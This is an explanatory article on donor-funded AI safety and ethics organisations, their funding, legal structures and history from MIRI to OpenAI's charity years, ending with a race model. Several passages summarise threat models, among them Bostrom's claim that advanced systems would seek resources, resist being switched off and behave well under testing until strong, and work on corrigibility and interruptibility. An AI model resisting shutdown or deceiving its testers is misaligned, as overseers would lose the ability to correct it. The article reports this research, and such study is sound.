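# Philanthropic AI projects and their contest with governments and companies over AI's priorities

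## Who tries to set AI's priorities, and by what means

Philanthropic AI projects are laboratories, research institutes, think tanks and campaigns that private donors fund in the hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will serve humanity as a whole. The first began around 2000. Most of the large donors made their money in technology. They include Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna; Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype; and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. The donors disagree about what AI's priorities should be. They also compete with companies, which build nearly all the advanced systems, and governments, which write the laws. Both have more money or more authority than any donor.

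Philanthropies, governments and companies compete over AI's priorities: which systems developers build, which risks researchers study, which rules lawmakers make first, and who pays for damage. A priority can take the form of a research agenda, a list of questions that a funder will pay people to work on. UKRI, the British public research funder, included explainable AI (systems whose outputs people can trace back to reasons) and edge computing (running software on nearby devices instead of in distant data centres) in its first AI strategy, and it has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. A priority can also be a safety requirement, such as keeping a working off-switch for a system, or a liability law that makes the developer, not the injured person, pay for damage. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds work on AI risk, lists off-switches and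 liability laws among Tallinn's aims.

Tuna argues that donors should have a part in this because companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful and no comparable incentives to make sure it enters society safely, according to the Observer's report of her remarks at Stanford. This slightly overstates the difference. A company loses customers when its product harms them, and leading developers pay, alongside philanthropies, into a joint AI Safety Fund. But Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts that fund at just over $10 million, so it is weak evidence against her argument.

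Tuna also argues that the timing of rules matters. She told Forbes India that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand could have prevented the accidents and let the industry grow. This history is debatable, since reactors also cost too much, but her argument explains why donors care so much about which rules come first.

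### The ideas behind the money

Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and work do the most good. Tuna prefers the ideas to the label. She told Forbes India that she asks how many people a cause affects, how many others already work on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress. Effective altruists call these criteria importance, neglectedness and tractability. They often favour causes the donor has no personal tie to. Otis Reid, who runs global health work at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that the couple mainly funds, told the magazine that a mediocre malaria charity in sub-Saharan Africa will save more lives than the best charity working on a very obscure American disease.

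The case for giving to AI projects rests largely on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Even a small chance of that would make AI enormously important. Few other funders supported such work in 2015, when Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) began to do so. The case is weakest on tractability, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant averted the way a malaria funder can count deaths. Two donors can therefore accept the whole argument and still fund quite different things.

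Researchers fall into two communities that compete for money and attention. AI safety formed largely around severe risks from advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AI ethics formed around present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Donors have backed both. In 2017, Hoffman gave $10 million to help launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which, according to the Observer, supported research on bias, accountability and AI in the public interest. The two communities' work overlaps. For example, a test that detects when a system is lying to its users is useful to both.

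### Five kinds of organisation and their legal forms

A mission-driven lab develops AI itself, under a charter or legal form that ties it to a public purpose. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a charity, and Anthropic are the best-known examples. Both are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Companies give up very little commercially by taking this form. *OpenAI completed restructuring*, an account of the lab's October 2025 conversion, notes that the new company can earn unlimited returns for its investors and could sell shares to the public. The duty to the public is also weaker than it sounds. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors who neglect the stated purpose, but the people whom that purpose concerns cannot.

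Grantmakers choose which organisations receive donors' money. Coefficient Giving recommends nearly all of Moskovitz and Tuna's grants, but most of the money flows through donor-advised funds and Good Ventures, the couple's private foundation, which holds about $10 billion. A private foundation is a type of charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It must serve a charitable purpose, may not back candidates, and has to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. Heavy taxes deter it from lobbying. A donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and suggests grants later, and outsiders usually cannot trace the money. In 2024 the foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori reported $126 million in grants, about $82 million of which went to one such fund, according to the Observer. Public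 filings do not show where the money went from there.

Think tanks study policy and publish proposals. In the United States they are usually 501(c)(3) charities too, but those with a wide base of donors may do a limited amount of lobbying. Such a think tank can draft a bill and explain it to a senator's staff, but it cannot tell voters to re-elect the senator. The Astralis Foundation, a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, funds the European Union work of one think tank, the Institute for Law & AI. According to Manifund, Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from parties active in AI policy, though no law requires it to.

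Donors who want to influence elections need other kinds of organizations. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and need not publish its donors' names, though donors get no charitable deduction. It often works alongside a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC must disclose its donors, but when an advocacy nonprofit gives it money, the disclosure names only the nonprofit. Both sides in the American fight over AI law used this pairing in the 2026 elections.

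The OpenAI Foundation fits none of these descriptions well. It makes grants, but it also controls an AI company, OpenAI Group, and owns part of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation also held a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its control comes from special voting rights rather than these holdings. Only the Foundation has those rights, which let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time.

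The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), an extract from a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. It therefore does not have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. It is also exempt from the US tax rule that generally stops private foundations from keeping more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

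### The means of influence

The most direct way to influence what AI exists is to build it. A lab with a leading system can test a safety measure on it and hope that rivals copy the measure. But building AI is expensive, and most donors who care about AI have never attempted it.

Most philanthropic funders try to set AI's priorities by paying researchers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety, to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). Several funders may also support the same group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Such grants don't guarantee a result, but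 they do determine which questions people work on full time.

Training and placing staff is a slower method. Donors pay for courses, mentoring and career advice, whose participants go on to jobs in labs, ministries, think tanks or the grantmakers themselves. People are scarcer than money at the moment. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

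Published proposals cost less than any of this, but they have no effect until someone with power adopts them. Donors also spend money on elections to try to change who holds power. Board seats and shares give donors a say inside a company.

Shares also create a conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. A donor who holds such a stake and also funds proposals on AI regulation could gain from some of those proposals and lose from others. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel suspicion of such a conflict. Coefficient Giving has since gone further with its own investments. By default, it now donates its equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund. This deals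 with the conflict but gives up any influence the shares carried.

### What companies and governments can do that donors cannot

Unlike a donor, a government can pass a law that binds every developer in its territory, fine those who break it, and compel them to hand over information. Even without new laws, it has advantages that few charities have. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, tests leading systems before companies release them and has priority access to public computing power. This testing still depends on the companies' cooperation, so a government's authority helps only where it chooses to use it.

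Companies decide what to train, when to release it and whom to give access. They can also raise money in ways a charity cannot. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, says that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion. Investors accept this because they expect profits later. A charity cannot offer them profits, so it can spend only what donors give it or what its assets earn.

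Donors can move faster than most public funders. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

### The present scale

Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, at $720–740 billion. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, compared with the $7.6 million it gave in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. By December it had approved commitments of $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* report.

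| Spender | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen AI safety funders together | about $0.57 billion | 2025 | sum of figures from Manifund |
| The same funders, expected | about $1.85 billion | 2026 | sum of figures from Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation, grants for all purposes | about $41 million | 2025 | Slashdot |
| OpenAI Foundation, commitments for all purposes | $1 billion | eight months to December 2026 | 凤凰网 |
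| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | each financial year | AI Security Institute |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |

The two totals for AI safety are rough because definitions vary and some of these funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice. Manifund credits Coefficient Giving with $409 million in 2025, which matches the sum of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving counts $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building the field, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. On either count, Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the money.

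The Foundation's $1 billion pledge is about 0.14% of the $720–740 billion the four companies plan to spend. At the planned rate, the companies would spend that much in about half a day.

This ratio is an imperfect comparison, because neither figure measures only spending on AI's priorities. The pledge overstates the charitable side, since much of the money is for disease research and other causes that have little to do with how anyone builds AI. Manifund expects the Foundation to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would lower the ratio to roughly 0.03%. The company figure is a construction budget for data centres that also run online shops, advertising and other firms' software, rather than the sum companies spend on deciding what AI should be for. A fairer comparison would set the grants against the companies' spending on their own safety research and lobbying.

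The ratio also leaves out power that does not depend on spending. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, could replace the board of OpenAI Group without making a grant. Donors can also redirect larger sums than they spend if they help change the law. A law requiring every developer to test its systems before release would make companies spend their own money on testing. But companies can pay for lobbyists too, and can afford more of them than donors can.

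## Donor-funded institutes, 2000 to 2015

The first of these private projects was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The singularity in its name is a hypothetical point when machines become smarter than people and nobody can predict what follows. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

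### Why the institute stopped trying to build AI

MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so they saw no reason to wait. The purpose on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was slightly more careful. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives it as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

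In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" for a machine whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He reasoned that a program able to rewrite its own code might quickly far surpass human ability. People could not count on restraining it by force, and any safeguard that relied on the machine being unintelligent or misinformed would eventually fail, so the machine needed good goals of its own. He thought this was feasible because he saw selfishness and the abuse of power as products of human evolution, which a designed mind would lack unless someone put them there.

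He also proposed a stopgap called controlled ascent, in which the program counts its own improvements. If it makes 50,000 without the programmers checking on it, it stops improving itself and calls them. At 51,000 it goes into stasis until they arrive. In his list of possible policies, he marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. In 2001 the institute therefore wanted designers to go first and lawmakers not to intervene.

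In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls changing his mind in late 2002, when he realised that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal if anyone had built it. Very few of the goals a powerful machine could have would leave people alive and well, so a builder who doesn't know how to give it one of those goals will almost certainly fail. He had argued for going ahead despite the gaps in his knowledge, but he now saw that a clever argument for taking a risk does not reduce it. He dropped his plan to start writing code and began studying the problem instead.

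Yudkowsky answered the obvious objection, that a project that stops to work on safety will lose to projects that don't, by saying that winning is pointless if the winner's machine kills everybody. Shane Legg, who co-founded the London AI company DeepMind two years later, made a better objection in the comments under the essay. He thought that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful system. If he was right, the careful group would be too late and might also have worked on the wrong problems.

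### A budget of about a million dollars

The institute relied on a few large gifts. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of its tax forms, found that three people gave $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, almost as much as Thiel gave in 2007.

MIRI's revenue grew from $914,898 in 2010 to $1,659,357 in 2015 and totaled about $8 million over those six years, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's gifts at $1,627,000 and Jaan Tallinn's at $1,631,447. Thiel stopped giving in 2015, so his total belongs almost entirely to this period, while Tallinn's covers gifts up to April 2026. Malo Bourgon (2016), who ran MIRI's operations, reports that MIRI received $526,316 from the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb in 2013, about 40% of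 that year's contributions.

At the start of 2015 MIRI's budget paid for three researchers, who worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. They asked, for example, what probability such a reasoner should give to a claim about digits of π that it has not yet calculated. This matters for safety because a machine that redesigns itself has to decide whether to rely on a successor without being able to check its every step. MIRI reported more progress than expected on this question in 2015, but only limited progress on corrigibility, the problem of designing a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

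MIRI's revenue later grew much larger, reaching $25.6 million in 2021, but it fell to $1.5 million in 2024, when MIRI spent $6.5 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest donors, who include Open Philanthropy and an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021.

### Oxford, Cambridge and *Superintelligence*

Universities could give the subject the academic standing that a small institute of self-taught researchers lacked. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its first funding came from James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers and had paid for a new Oxford school to study the century's large problems. Oxford closed the institute in 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money.

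The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge grew out of a conversation between Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price in a Copenhagen taxi. Tallinn told Price that in his gloomier moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. They founded the centre in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn contributed roughly $200,000. The centre studies pandemics and other dangers as well as AI. Conventional charities soon gave larger sums. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded £10 million for a related Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, which Price also led.

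Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the case in steps that other academics could challenge individually. He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Nearly every goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A system that knows people are testing it may behave well until it is strong enough not to need to, so good behaviour in tests proves little. If the first such system improves very quickly, it may gain a lead that nobody can reverse, so people would not get a second attempt.

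It follows that people should learn how to control such a system before anyone builds one. Bostrom wanted society to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but he did not ask governments to ban AI research. His near-term priorities were strategic analysis (working out which actions would help, since many might backfire) and building a community of capable researchers and thoughtful donors. These priorities suited his institute, which did strategic analysis and needed donors, but they were also reasonable for a problem that almost nobody had studied.

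The argument depends heavily on how fast AI systems improve. If they improve gradually, developers can find and correct their mistakes on weak systems before they build strong ones. Ben Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research in 2009, had already made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's version in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his reconstruction of the argument, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve very fast, and would then probably end up with values that leave no room for people. Goertzel agreed that this conclusion follows from the premises, but he rejected the premises.

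### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also joined the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others had founded that March.

The institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. The organisers invited academics and company researchers, including many who had never worked on AI's risks, and asked them to identify research that would make AI more beneficial. They also circulated an open letter, which they published on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google.

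A twelve-page research agenda came with the letter. It sorted the technical work under four headings:

- Verification asks whether engineers built a system to its specification.
- Validity asks whether that specification was the right one.
- Security concerns attacks from outside.
- Control asks whether people can still fix a system after they have built it wrongly.

The agenda also covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs. Tegmark deliberately kept it broad to find common ground between people who feared extinction and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the donor-funded Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. This breadth made the letter easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer was. Signing also committed nobody to changing their own work. In its 2023 letter, Tegmark's institute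 asked for a much bigger commitment, a pause in training the largest systems.

### How Musk's money was spent

Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute within days of the letter. The institute ran an open competition, as a public research funder would. Nearly 300 teams sent in short proposals, the institute invited the stronger teams to submit full versions, and a panel of experts reviewed those. In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, roughly $190,000 each on average. Open Philanthropy paid about $1.2 million of this and Musk paid the rest.

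The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom. Most of the others went to university researchers. Several projects studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Percy Liang at Stanford on systems that detect their own failures. Other grants paid for work on AI's economic effects and on keeping weapons under meaningful human control.

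MIRI, which had worked on the subject for longer than anyone, received little of this money. Bourgon reports $166,943 in 2015 and expected about $80,000 in each of the next two years, which would total just under 5% of the round. The Future of Life Institute was using the grants to interest mainstream computer scientists, and it could do so only by funding questions they already considered scientific.

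The grants were tiny compared with what companies were spending. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for at least $400 million, according to press reports, more than 50 times the total for all 37 grants. In 2015 its parent, Alphabet, spent $12.3 billion on research and development, or about as much every five hours as the grants were worth in total. That comparison overstates the gap because Alphabet's figure covers all its research, from phones to medical devices. In November 2015 Toyota alone promised $1 billion over five years for an AI research institute.

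But the grants were large for AI safety, totaling more than four times what MIRI spent that year. Few companies had anyone working on the subject full time. Computer scientists could now get paid to work on it without leaving their university posts.

### Was the worry premature?

Many AI researchers thought it was too early to work on making human-level AI safe. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody knew how to build anything close to human-level AI, so nobody could say what would make it safe. Ng also thought talk of killer robots distracted people from a nearer problem, the jobs that AI would displace.

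Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. MIRI's supporters liked the comparison too, and in 2015 MIRI published a study by Katja Grace of Szilard's efforts to limit the danger of nuclear weapons. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that never worked. A stronger reply is that if the research needs decades, waiting until the danger is obvious leaves too little time to do it.

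Ng's objection now looks weak on timing but stronger on method, where it resembles Legg's. Companies went on to build neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and MIRI's mathematics of ideal reasoners has had little direct use in making them safer. Research on learning what people want has been more directly useful, since developers now routinely train their systems on human judgements of the systems' answers.

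MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The organisation now considers extinction extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend frontier AI research, a forecast that many researchers reject. It marked regulation with a minus sign in 2001, but now focuses on persuading officials and the public that a suspension is needed.

### What changed by the end of 2015

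Donors changed what respectable researchers would discuss. Russell and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, became advisers to MIRI in 2015. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote a paper on how to keep a system from learning to resist interruption, and presented it at a mainstream AI conference in 2016. Bourgon credits Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference with much of the new interest. Rapid progress in neural networks after 2012 would have drawn some attention to the risks anyway, but so many university researchers probably would not have started projects on them in the same year without someone offering to pay.

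The direction of AI research hardly changed. The companies kept building more capable systems, and none of them gave up a line of work because of the letter. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board when they sold the company to Google, but Google never publicly named the board's members.

The donors' circle also helped speed up the race to build advanced AI. In 2006 the Singularity Institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Thiel's support. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis used the 2010 Summit to approach Thiel, whose investment fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Tallinn and Musk also invested in the company. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but people who feared advanced AI helped fund the first well-funded company that set out to build it. Musk soon decided that grants were not enough to counter Google, and in December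 2015 he helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI.

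## OpenAI as a charity, 2015 to 2019

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory to Musk in an email in May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would own the technology on behalf of the world while the researchers earned start-up-style pay. A month later he named five people who could govern it, including himself, Musk, Bill Gates and Moskovitz.

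These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails that OpenAI published and others that became public through Musk's later lawsuit. The record has gaps because each side chose exhibits to support its case and the founders settled some things by phone. The founders were still much franker in these messages than in anything they said publicly at the time.

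### Why the founders wanted a nonprofit

The founders feared that one company would control AGI, and Google, which already owned DeepMind, was the most likely candidate. Their fear differed from Yudkowsky's because it applied even if AGI did exactly what its owners wanted, since the owners might end up more powerful than any government. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, later wrote that they too worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", though nothing in the emails shows that he wanted one.

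The founders' remedy was to spread the technology widely. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) argued that a lab with no need to earn a return could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents. In a 2016 draft answer to *Wired* magazine, Brockman reasoned that if many people have AI of about the same capability, together they can keep any one bad actor in check.

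Sharing AI openly protects people only if defending against a dangerous system is about as easy as attacking with one. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court records warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to human-level AI. He thought it was right to share everything for the time being, partly because this helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

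Within a month of the launch, the founders privately expected to stop sharing their research at some point. Their public statement originally hinted at this. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reprinted the statement for the Future of Life Institute, says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

The nonprofit form also attracted staff. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. One member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. People who believed in the mission would work for much less than they could earn elsewhere, which for a while was worth as much to OpenAI as a large donation.

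### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and urged them to announce $1 billion instead. He promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. In its founding statement, OpenAI said that Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and several others had together committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

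The charity raised roughly $135 million, or about 13.5% of the $1 billion pledge, according to OpenAI (2024). Less than $45 million of that came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk's side has since said in court that he gave about $38 million. Musk had promised to cover the rest of the pledge, which on OpenAI's figures would have meant giving more than $800 million more. But the founders had set no date for the payments, and the announcement had already served its main purpose of making a new lab look like a serious rival to Google.

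In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the largest gift OpenAI received from a grantmaker, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, a lab building such systems would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research.

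Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted other labs and safety groups too, but some of the people it relied on to judge AI research had a conflict of interest.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was getting an endorsement rather than money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet it seemed too small to matter to OpenAI. That was a natural assumption about a lab with $1 billion in pledges, but the grant turned out to be more than a fifth of everything OpenAI raised in donations. His other point, that Open Philanthropy's support made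 it easier for people who worried about AI to think of OpenAI as being on their side, holds up better.

### The 2017 dispute over computing and control

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the economics of AI research had changed. A company with a large cluster of computers used to be able to run more experiments than a university, but not much bigger ones. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of processors, so one experiment could be about 100 times larger than anything one machine could run in the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

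OpenAI, which was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, had about 600 GPUs, the chips used for training neural networks. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that Google Brain, another of Google's labs, had around 100,000. The extra chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, which donors could afford. But spending would have to grow exponentially after that, and Sutskever thought AGI might take nearly $10 billion of hardware, more than 70 times what donors ever gave.

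By July, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that a charity was still the right structure. In August, OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. They then spent six weeks arguing about who would control a new company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold 50–60% of the shares. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. But under his own rules, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four directors could have blocked a newcomer and kept him in control for as long as he liked.

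Brockman and Sutskever would not accept this. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended. They also didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and they asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would pay nothing more until they firmly committed to staying.

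Reid Hoffman gave OpenAI money for salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his. Without another rich donor, the founders could hardly have refused Musk.

Two other plans failed that winter. The first was an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital token to the public. OpenAI's safety staff worried about the consequences, and Musk said it would destroy the lab's credibility. The second was to merge OpenAI into Tesla, Musk's car company. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, thought sales of self-driving cars could eventually pay for AI research on Google's scale. In its account of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says the merger would have brought a budget of $1 billion immediately, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

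Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) announced that his departure would prevent a future conflict of interest as Tesla did more AI work, and that he would keep donating. The conflict was real, but three weeks earlier he had also told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's announcement also named new donors, including Tallinn and McCaleb, who had both given to MIRI.

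### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI said that its main duty is to humanity and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

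The most unusual part of OpenAI's 2018 charter was a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The aim was to prevent a close race in which neither lab felt able to spend another six months on testing.

OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. A rival might well keep its progress secret, and a lab that thought it was ahead would never need to ask. The project most likely to get there first was DeepMind, which the founders did not trust, so the promise was weakest in the case where people would most have needed it.

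OpenAI took the promise seriously enough to repeat it to investors in 2019 and warn them that they might get nothing if OpenAI merged with another lab. But it never publicly invoked the promise, and the principles it published in April 2026 leave the promise out, according to Euronews (2026).

### What another team does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates OpenAI, shows why such a promise might be valuable. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

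Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9, another has 0.7, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The first team wins by 0.4 to 0.2, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. If the second team cuts its safety to 0.2, it wins by 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

How far teams go depends on how much they dislike losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

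s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams will each choose a safety level of 1/2. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now has a 0.01 higher chance of ending in disaster, so it also loses 0.005 and has no reason to change its safety level.

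When a third team joins, each team wins only a third of the time, so its own recklessness harms it less often. All three cut their safety to 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

Knowledge makes things worse in this example. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ and e still at 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows every capability |
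|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

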